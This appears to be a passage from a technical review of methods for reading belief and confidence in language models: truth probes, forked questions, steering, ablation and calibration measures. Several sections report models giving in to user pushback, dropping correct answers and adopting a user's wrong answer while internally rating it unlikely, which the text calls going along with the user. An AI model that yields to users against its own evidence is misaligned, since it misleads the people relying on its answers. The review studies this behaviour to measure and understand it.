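Decisions seem to settle early less consistently in longer tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that only 37.0 per cent of decisions settled before the agent's reasoning first mentioned a relevant action. The preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before it settled. The accuracy of the agent's reported beliefs barely changed around the time the choice settled, from 82.8 to 83.0 per cent. A settled choice is therefore a poor sign that the agent's beliefs have just changed.

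### Questions that change the work

A question can also alter the reasoning that follows it. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupted models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about their own solution. They trained a probe to predict how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. The probe predicted better with activations from both before and after the question than with either alone. Both sets of activations came from before anyone had answered the question, so the improvement could not come from new information in a reply.

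The probe's average squared error, called the Brier score, was 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest. These scores alone do not show that the probe is accurate. They are better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50 per cent, but on problems that a model solves nine times out of ten, always guessing 90 per cent would score 0.09. Comparing the versions of the probe is more informative, because it suggests that the change a question causes carries information about the work.

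When a model answered its own question and used the answer to rewrite a step, the rewrite was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. A question can therefore reveal a model's uncertainty without leading it to the right answer. This is another reason to ask for an immediate answer when a fork is meant to capture the model's view at the end of the last turn.

### From moods to facts

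An internal readout taken at the start of a forked answer already reflects the question and its format. This finding about moods should apply directly to facts too, because "Answer in one word" imposes a format much as "only output the number" does. The readout therefore cannot simply replace one taken at the end of the previous turn, even if the fork leaves no trace in the main conversation.

The weak connection between mood ratings and the model's earlier state may not carry over to factual questions. A model has the capital of Australia stored in its weights and can retrieve it whenever a question calls for it, but it has no comparable record of how happy it is at turn 6. Factual questions also have a definite subject, whereas the mood ratings tracked other moods about as well as the mood they asked about. A forked factual answer can therefore be a reliable measure of the model's disposition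 even if the model formed the relevant representation only after reading the question.

Martorell and Bianchi contrast their findings with two results on factual confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found in *How do LLMs compute verbal confidence?* (2026) that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes an answer, and keeps it until someone asks. Hefan Zhang and colleagues found that removing a request for confidence from a multiple-choice prompt barely changed the answer probabilities of assistant models. In both cases the model already had a question to answer, as it did at turn 1 of the Canberra conversation, so the results are less relevant to a belief that the dialogue has not touched on. Opinions and moral judgements may fall between facts and moods, since a model may have no single stored answer to retrieve.

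A researcher can adapt the design from *Don't Ask* to check a factual question. After turn 2, the researcher uses a truth probe to measure how strongly the model represents "Canberra is the capital" as true when it begins each of three different replies. The numbers here are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| The model is about to reply to | Reading for Canberra |
|---|---|
| the user's next real message | 0.40 |
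| "What is the capital of Australia? Answer in one word." | 0.85 |
| "How many words were in your last reply? Answer with a number." | 0.75 |

The question about the capital raises the reading by 0.45, but the unrelated question raises it by 0.35. Most of the increase would therefore come from the short-answer format or the interruption, and only 0.10 from asking about the capital. If the unrelated question had left the reading at 0.40, the whole increase would come from asking about the capital.

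Steering can then test whether the forked answer draws on the earlier state. The researcher shifts the activations along the truth direction only up to the end of turn 2, before the question, and compares the probability of "Canberra" with and without the shift. A large change would show that the answer depends on what the model represented before the question. No change would be harder to interpret, because the model might have retrieved the fact from its weights again when asked, or it might not use the chosen direction.

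## Reading belief from the model's internal activations

The truth probe in the last example turned activations into a score for whether "Canberra is the capital" is true. Researchers build such probes from statements they already know to be true or false, so a probe's accuracy in a conversation depends on how closely the conversation resembles those statements.

### Building a linear probe

The researcher collects equal numbers of true and false statements, such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Toronto is the capital of Canada". The model processes each one, and the researcher saves the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last. Each statement becomes a long list of numbers, h, with the label true or false. The probe is a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, which together give the score

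s = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "true".

Researchers commonly choose the weights in one of two ways. Logistic regression treats s as log-odds and adjusts w and b until the resulting probabilities best fit the labels. The difference of means subtracts the average h of the false statements from the average h of the true ones to get w. If each h had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, w would be (2, 0) and the second number would not affect the probe's score.

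Logistic regression can pick up finer distinctions, but with thousands of weights it can also fit a few hundred labels perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on questions not used to fit it.

The usual test score is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A result well below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks false statements above true ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so if a conversation raised all six scores by 5, the AUROC would still be 0.89, although the probe would now classify every statement as true.

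### Readings with and without an appended question

A passive reading uses only text already in the conversation. After turn 2 of the Canberra conversation, the researcher would apply the probe to the activations from the model's apology. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used early activations in this way to predict whether a model would later accept a user's false claim. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, aim to decode from activations the facts that a text states, such as who does which job in "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

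Passive readings don't change the model's state, but the researcher can't choose which claim they measure. The apology may have no token that completes a claim about Canberra, and a probe trained on complete claims may then give a meaningless score.

The alternative is to append a question and an answer in a fork and read the activations at the answer. Lampinen and colleagues add a yes/no question as the user's message and "Yes" as the model's reply, and save the activations while the model processes "Yes". They then do the same with "No". Because they write both answers themselves, they get a reading for the answer the model would have given and for the one it would have rejected.

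Many truth readings that researchers call internal are of this kind, so a question could shift them, just as one shifted Martorell and Bianchi's mood readings. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their own questions may shift the representations, for instance by changing the role the model is playing.

### Opposite day

To train their probe, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The model then rewrote each question to reverse the correct answer, so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 90 per cent of the questions and held out the rest.

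They summarise the probe's scores for a set of questions as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its factual answer, aᵢ⁻ is its non-factual answer and φ is the probe's score. In an invented example, the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. If "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores −1.5 at turn 0, the margin is 3.5. If they score −0.5 and 1.0 after turn 2, the margin is −1.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes any shift that affects both answers equally. A negative total means that the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall, though it may still score the factual answer higher on some questions.

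In the first test, a short scripted exchange, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply agrees by stating the opposite ("since today is not opposite day..."), and two more turns give examples, including an answer that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the first turn and then became negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

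The model's own answers also reversed, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. This suggests that the probe had learned to recognise the answer the model should give. In ordinary conversations that is also the true answer, so the training questions could not show which of the two the probe had learned to recognise.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on questions asked both in an empty context and with an opposite-day prompt, always labeling answers by the real facts. The new probe had to rank true answers higher even when the prompt called for false ones. They used this probe for the rest of the study.

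### Dialogues that reverse the reading

They then replayed two longer conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a role play, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

In the chakra dialogue, as in the consciousness one, the margin stayed roughly steady for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The model's answers changed similarly, as the table of its accuracy (in per cent) shows.

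| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness dialogue | Chakra dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The percentages could come from as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 9 about chakras. The consciousness result also depends on counting "No" as the factual answer when the model is asked whether it has subjective experiences, and that answer is contested. The chakra result is better evidence that a conversation can make a probe rank plainly false answers above true ones.

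The general questions appeared stable partly because the researchers chose which layer to read based in part on how well the probe handled those questions in the conversations they were testing. However, the general questions also kept higher margins than the topic questions at every layer after truth became decodable, about a third of the way through the model.

The margin also reversed when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on the replayed script. The margin reversed less strongly in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly moved in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B's margin reversed on opposite day, but with no conversation the model answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

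*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also tests a method that needs no labels. The method finds a truth direction by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. After a long conversation, the directions it found often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

Further tests varied the model's role in the text. One used a scripted argument between two language models, in which one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Another test added a turn to the chakra dialogue in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero.

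In the last test, the model wrote stories at the user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious changed it more, but much less than the conversations did.

The effect of steering also varied with the conversation. Activations at the answer token come too late to affect the answer, so the researchers fitted a separate direction at the token before it. With no conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". The same push still favoured "Yes" after the consciousness dialogue, but it made "No" more likely after the chakra dialogue. The effect of steering at turn 0 therefore may not hold later in a conversation. The experiment also does not show that the model uses the direction behind the margin scores, because that direction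 came from a different token.

### A changed belief, a role or a faulty probe

A negative margin could mean that the model's belief has changed, that it is playing a character who holds the belief, or that the probe no longer measures truth for these questions. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation.

The two-sided argument is good evidence for this explanation, because an ordinary belief would not reverse each time the speaker changed. The partial recovery after one turn of self-criticism and the weak effect of fiction also fit it. The researchers also cite the similar results from replayed and self-written conversations, but these are weak evidence. The model's state does not depend on who wrote the text, so a replayed script should have much the same effect under any of the three explanations.

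Roles and beliefs are also hard to separate completely. If the persona holds the belief, as Beckmann and Butlin think it might, each side of the argument has its own belief and the probe reads the current speaker's. The distinction still matters in practice in the Canberra case, because if the model is only playing along with the user, the probe's reading should recover when a fork gives the model a different role, such as marking a geography exam.

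The probe could fail if the conversation changed how the model encodes truth in general. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how adding context rotates and rescales the direction that separates true from false statements. If the separation becomes r times as large and its direction turns by an angle θ, a probe along the original direction measures r cos θ times the original separation. When r is 1, this is half the original separation at 60 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that. Across four models and four datasets, the directions with and without context were roughly at right angles in the early layers and converged in the middle layers, so a probe trained without the context should transfer best in the middle layers.

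A single rotation of this kind can't explain the dialogue results, because it would also have reversed the general facts. However, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that some truth directions are general and others are specific to a domain. If so, a conversation about chakras might change how the model encodes claims about chakras but not claims about physics.

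*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail even when the truth is still readable from the model's activations. A probe fitted only in contexts where the model complied could not distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. A new linear probe, whose training set also included labelled examples from a rival context, recovered the truth from the final layer with an AUROC of 1.000. The new probe also had more training data, and the paper leaves a comparison with equal amounts of data to future work.

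Opposite-day training is a similar fix, but it separates truth from the expected answer in only one way. Probes trained with and without it gave much the same results in the two dialogues, so the fix may not have extended to role play.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoded "truth" as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. One proposed explanation for such directions is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text full of false claims about chakras might then make further false claims look normal. On its own, this mechanism would also cause some reversal on general facts, so it fits the results only if it operates topic by topic.

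Truth readings can also move without any obvious role play. In *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions*, Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026) had two language models work together on a task through dialogue. According to *Not One Belief*, they found that one model's assertion can shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. In the Canberra conversation, the user's claim to have grown up in Australia could likewise lower the reading for Canberra before the model has agreed to anything.

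The results are best explained by a direction that tracks what the current speaker would treat as correct, which in ordinary conversation is usually the truth. Fitting a new probe inside the chakra dialogue would test this. The researcher would label half of the questions with their real answers, fit the probe on those and test it on the other half, using enough questions to make the result reliable. A high AUROC would mean the model still encodes the truth and the old probe had missed it. A result near 0.5 would suggest the dialogue had removed the distinction between true and false, or changed its encoding so that a linear probe can't detect it.

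### Checks that a probe should pass

A good score on held-out questions doesn't show that a probe has found the intended property, or that the model uses it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) applied an unusually thorough set of checks to a different kind of probe, which predicts whether a model is about to give in to a user. They read the probe passively, at the last token before the model replies to the user's objection.

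Eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models each answered up to 568 trivia questions. When a model's first answer was correct, the user objected in one of four ways: simple doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress or an appeal to other people's opinions. Each kind of objection had five wordings, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single sentence.

- **Matched questions.** The researchers used only questions on which the model gave in to some objections and held out against others. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first within each question, then averaged the differences. Otherwise the probe might have learned to separate hard questions from easy ones. To test it, they left out one question at a time.
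- **Shuffled labels.** They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and refitted the probe. The real AUROC had to exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations, and also had to reach 0.70.
- **Positive control.** The same procedure had to find a direction that certainly exists, the one separating dialogues with an objection from those without. It scored 1.000 in every model. This rules out gross errors in the procedure, but the control is so easy that it can't show whether the procedure would detect a subtle direction.
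- **Ablation.** They removed the direction from the model's activations and measured whether it gave in less often.

Ablation subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. If v is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The researchers did this at every layer. The last column of the table shows the change in how often the model gave in, with 95 per cent intervals.

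| Model | Matched questions | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Change after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | – |
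| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Only the three largest models reached 0.70, and ablation clearly worked in only one of them. Qwen 7B gave in 17.8 per cent of the time before ablation and 13.0 per cent after, so it still gave in about three-quarters as often. In Llama 8B, a direction that had passed both statistical tests had no detectable effect. A truth probe could fail in the same way, accurately separating true from false statements along a direction that the model doesn't use.

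Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a probe exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether ablation will have an effect. Three models are too few to establish that, and the researchers did not run the ablation on Qwen 14B. The interval for Qwen 1.5B also includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its result doesn't clearly differ from that of Qwen 7B. Removing a random direction from Qwen 7B itself would be a more direct control.

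The matching also has a weakness, because the researchers used each kind of objection only once per question. A dialogue in which the model gave in therefore always contained a different kind of objection from its matched partner, and the probe might be partly detecting the user's wording. To test this, the researchers fitted a separate direction within each kind of objection. These directions were broadly similar, so wording was unlikely to be the main signal.

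Searching many places for the best probe also risks finding one that scores well by chance. Aamir and Bin Adil also tested every attention head, the separate units that bring in information from earlier tokens. In the smallest Qwen model, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.742, which looks better than most results in the table. But the best head also reached at least 0.742 in about 5 per cent of the runs with shuffled labels. A paper that reports its best layer or head should compare it with the best result from shuffled labels, not with a typical one.

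The labels depended partly on numerical precision. When the researchers reran the same model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, always taking the most probable token, only 88.4 or 89.6 per cent of the labels stayed the same, depending on the 16-bit format. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the reply builds on that token. A fork should therefore run at the same precision as the original conversation.

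Llama 8B fell into repetitive loops in 13 per cent of dialogues when the researchers ran it in the program they used to alter activations, but in under 1 per cent when they ran the same weights in their usual program. The grades for the replies are also uncertain, because the language model that assigned them agreed with one of the researchers on only 81 per cent of a sample of 200.

### BeliefTrack

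A researcher can judge a belief reading much more precisely when the correct belief is known at every turn. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a test built to meet this condition. In one of its two tasks, the model has a list of possible rules and learns which triples of numbers satisfy the hidden rule. If (3, 8, 1) doesn't satisfy it, the rule can't be "the sum is greater than 10", but it could still be "the numbers ascend". In the other task, the model identifies faults in an electrical circuit. After each turn, the model lists the hypotheses that remain possible, and a program works out the correct list.

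The test covers three kinds of error: changing the list when new evidence adds nothing, failing to revise it when the user corrects earlier evidence, and being swayed by irrelevant remarks such as praise or a confident assertion. A case counted as a failure if the model made the error in any of three runs. Qwen3.5 9B failed 43 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the kind of error. Rewarding it during training for lists that overlapped with the correct one substantially reduced failures.

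Xu and colleagues' "probe" is a hidden re-ask rather than a linear probe. They cut the dialogue off at a chosen turn, ask the model to rank all the hypotheses, and track the rank of a correct one. Correct hypotheses tended to fall in the ranking as the dialogue went on, and the untrained model sometimes ranked one first but left it off its list. That is a gap between answers to two different requests, although the researchers call it a gap between latent belief and output.

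Their steering experiment does use activations. They took cases the model answered incorrectly before the reward training and correctly after it. For each case, they subtracted the untrained model's activations from the trained model's at the last token before the answer, then averaged the differences across cases. Adding a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations reduced its failures without changing its weights.

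| Task | Unneeded change (% fewer failures) | Missed correction (% fewer failures) | Irrelevant remarks (% fewer failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule discovery | 78.6 | 92.3 | 48.8 |
| Circuit faults | 20.7 | 23.5 | 12.8 |

The figures for rule discovery are probably too high. The researchers chose the layer and the strength of the push using the same cases they used to measure its effect. The untrained model had also already got those cases wrong, and it would probably have got some of them right on another attempt. The circuit results are a fairer estimate because the researchers used the same settings there without adjusting them.

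Even so, the direction captures an average change produced by training, which could include closer attention to evidence or better formatting of the list, so it doesn't identify what the model believes about any particular rule or fault. To show that they had found a belief, the researcher would need to push the activations towards one named hypothesis and check that only that hypothesis became more likely to appear on the list.

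## Four measures compared on the same dialogues

Most studies take only one kind of reading. If one study uses a probe, another uses P(True), and they reach opposite conclusions about pushback, the cause may be the readout, the model, the questions or what the user said. In *Not One Belief*, Duc-Vinh Tran ruled out most explanations other than the readout by taking four readings from identical transcripts. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset.

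### Separating the objection from the answer

Each dialogue begins with a question and the model's answer. The user then sends a second message, and Tran varied two parts of it. The speech act is whether the user asks again, agrees or objects. The payload is the answer, right or wrong, that some messages supply. In the Canberra conversation, "I think that's wrong" would be an objection without a payload, and "I'd say it's Sydney" would supply a payload without an explicit objection. Pushback experiments usually combine an objection with a payload, so they can't show which one changed the answer.

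Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of the 200 questions correctly at first. The table shows what each second message did to its answers.

| User's second message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | 111 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 113 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 | 60 |
| Gives the right answer | 57 | 10 | 166 |
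| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 169 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 43 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 89 |

Tran concludes that the supplied answer changes the model's answer and the speech act does not. The counts support this for repairs. Supplying the right answer fixed 65 of the 81 errors, and all but eight of those were still fixed when the objection was dropped. Twenty-seven everyday rewordings of the messages gave a similar contrast. Asking again fixed no errors, but that result is less informative because the message also included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong.

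For damage, the conclusion is too strong. An objection with no payload broke 71 of the 119 right answers, almost as many as a bare wrong answer did. The two parts also don't simply add up, since an objection combined with a wrong answer broke only 30. One possibility is that an explicit challenge to a specific answer prompts the model to defend it, but the experiment doesn't test this. (Most of the 15 answers that the right answer apparently broke are not real losses. Tran attributes at least 80 per cent of such cases to the program that matched the model's answers against the accepted ones.)

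A repaired answer doesn't necessarily show a new belief either, because the model may just be repeating what the user told it. On two other question sets, 70 to 91 per cent of the repaired answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B copied the user's wording exactly.

Asking the model repeatedly, without supplying an answer, had corrected only three of the 81 errors by the tenth turn, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. The fresh chat is a weak test because the model always chose its most probable token, so it should have given nearly the same answer as before. The simplest explanation is that the model didn't know these answers.

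### How the four readings moved

Tran took these readings after each of the model's answers:

- Verbalised confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes alongside its answer.
- Sequence likelihood is the length-normalised likelihood of the answer's tokens.
- P(True) comes from asking the model to judge whether its answer is true.
- The frozen probe is a linear probe that Tran trained to separate right from wrong answers at turn 1, then applied unchanged at turn 2. It uses last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens.

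The next table gives the average change from the first answer to the second, with the change in accuracy for comparison. Both messages in the table that supply an answer also contain an objection.

| User's second message | Verbalised | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 | −0.025 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 | −0.030 |
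| Gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 | −0.150 |
| Gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 | +0.250 |

Verbalised confidence fell every time, even when the user agreed or when accuracy rose by 25 points. Much of the drop probably comes from the wording of the longer request, which mentions the possibility of being wrong. Tran attributes the drop to the number of turns, but "Again, briefly." also adds a turn, and it lowered verbalised confidence by only 0.01.

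Likelihood rose because the context now contained an answer to copy. A model that has just written "Canberra" assigns the same word a high probability the second time, whether or not the answer is correct. The rise was smallest after a wrong suggestion, when more of the answers changed.

P(True) barely moved on average unless the user suggested a wrong answer. When that suggestion led the model to abandon a right answer, P(True) fell by 0.845. The model had adopted the user's answer but rated it far less likely to be true than its previous one, which looks more like going along with the user than being convinced. When the user suggested a right answer, the average change was near zero, but P(True) rose by 0.148 where the model's answer went from wrong to right and fell by 0.411 where it went from right to wrong.

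The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Verbalised confidence fell on all six question sets that Tran tried with this model, but it did not fall consistently in any other model, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose after all four messages. Asking again still raised likelihood in three of four other models. P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its first value in all four, and the average probe score fell in three.

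### A probe that follows the answer kept

The probe was trained to predict correctness, but its average score rose without the answers becoming more accurate. When the model was asked again, all 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, yet their average score rose by 0.38. That accounts for the whole average rise of 0.15 across the 200 questions (81 × 0.38 / 200 ≈ 0.15).

Splitting the results by what happened to the answer makes the pattern clearer.

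| User's second message | The model's answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong answer | right, then wrong | −0.845 | −0.35 |
| Gives a wrong answer | stayed wrong | −0.171 | +0.27 |
| Asks again | stayed wrong | +0.012 | +0.38 |
| Gives the right answer | wrong, then right | +0.148 | +0.64 |

A measure of truth should rise in the last row and stay roughly level in the middle two, but the probe's score rose in all three. Tran therefore calls the probe a persistence readout, meaning that it tracks the answer the model keeps. The score rose by 0.40 even in the 67 of 81 cases where the second answer matched the first word for word, so the probe must have been responding to the surrounding dialogue.

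Part of the rise comes from how Tran trained the probe. With only 200 questions to fit, the probe learned the turn-1 labels perfectly. Its scores therefore started near 0 for wrong answers and near 1 for right ones, so any disturbance at turn 2 would tend to raise the low scores and lower the high ones. This could produce the same signs as in the table even if the probe's scores were unrelated to persistence.

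Tran later addressed this by refitting the probe five times, each time scoring only questions that it had not seen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rise on wrong answers survived at 0.32, both after asking again and after agreement. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.20 after asking again and 0.12 after agreement, once Tran had removed stray text that the model had written after its answers. The other four models failed this check:

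- Qwen2-7B rose by 0.07 and 0.02, and both intervals included zero.
- Qwen2.5-14B fell by 0.10 after asking again and rose by 0.12 after agreement.
- Mistral 7B and Phi-4 fell.

Without held-out questions, the rise appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set, mostly because of how the probe was fitted. The remaining result covers two fairly small models.

The comparison of measures is also exploratory, because Tran noticed the pattern of disagreement only after testing two predictions registered before generating any data. The first was that verbalised confidence would rise under misleading persuasion while the probe's estimate would not, but verbalised confidence fell by 0.17. The second was that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than verbalised confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The main models have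 3 to 14 billion parameters and gave short answers, so long discussions with current frontier models could give different results.

### When a wrong suggestion improves calibration

Researchers often summarise a confidence measure by its expected calibration error (ECE), which compares confidence with accuracy. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

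ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. A lower ECE means better calibration. If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on five answers and 0.6 on another five, and gets three right in each group, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

The table below gives scores for the four measures before and after the user objects and supplies a wrong answer. It also gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe figures come from held-out questions.

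| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Using the same transcripts, a study of verbalised confidence would report that misleading the model improved its calibration. A study of likelihood would report that calibration became much worse, and a study of P(True) would report little change.

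The apparent improvement is misleading in any case. Average verbalised confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both times, at 0.28 when accuracy was 0.59 and 0.10 when accuracy was 0.44.

The same measure can give opposite results for the same model and question set. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Its ECE for verbalised confidence rose from 0.436 to 0.582 after pushback, while Tran's fell. The calibration of likelihood got worse in both studies. Zhang and colleagues drew their messages from a mixture that included doubt, insults and appeals to popular opinion, and they sampled the model's answers at a temperature of 0.7. Either difference from Tran's study might explain the opposite results.

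A measure can also have a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 59 per cent of the time and always reports 59 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found something close to this in small Qwen2.5 models (*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 2026). Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE (0.033) than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.068). But it stayed near the average accuracy, and it separated right from wrong answers only half as well, as measured by a standard score called resolution.

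An answer's likelihood also depends on the text before it, so naming the measure doesn't fully specify the measurement. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed each model's answer and verbalised confidence and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its likelihood. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, moving from a bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer shifted the gap in ECE between the two measures by an average of 0.287, when the gap itself had averaged 0.304. In eight of the 20 combinations, the shift reversed which measure had the lower ECE. The text before the answer always differs between turn 1 and turn 2 of a conversation, so the likelihood will probably change somewhat even if the model's view doesn't.

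### Confidence as willingness to commit

Verbalised confidence also differs from other measures when nobody challenges the model's answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer a question and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice before they stated their confidence.

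Verbalised confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Answer probabilities predicted both about equally well in the four models that answered without reasoning.

This difference alone wouldn't establish two separate states, because if a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict the decision very well even if it estimates correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalised confidence that answer probabilities could explain. If the remainder were noise, it should predict nothing. In the models without reasoning, it still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

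The activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. A probe applied just after the model's answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted whether the model would later withhold it with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran then took the direction associated with verbalised confidence, removed its overlap with the direction for answer probabilities, and steered the model along what was left. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. This is considerably better evidence for two components than a difference in averages, because one component still affected behaviour after Kumaran removed its overlap with the other.

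Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the same separation in three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its verbalised confidence. Both worked, but in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.)

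That figure is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Readings along perpendicular directions can also be correlated if the activations tend to vary along both at once. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and again found little more overlap than expected by chance.

The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. With a different method, which subtracts average activations, the cosine between them was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. A confidence direction found under one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

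### One state or several

Measures that respond to different messages, and disagree on the same transcript, could still all estimate a single hidden confidence if each is also affected by something else. Tran's inference that they cannot therefore doesn't hold as stated. Two thermometers can measure the same air, but if one hangs in the sun, a passing cloud will lower only that one's reading. Similarly, likelihood could combine the model's confidence with a bonus for repetition, and verbalised confidence could combine it with a reaction to the word "wrong".

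Psychologists test for this problem with state-trace analysis. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* explains that if one hidden variable drives two measures, and neither measure falls as the variable rises, the measures must rise and fall together, so a plot of one against the other should never slope downward. If it does, there are at least two hidden variables, or one measure sometimes falls as the variable rises. A dissociation, where a condition changes one measure and not the other, is weaker evidence of several variables. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring them.

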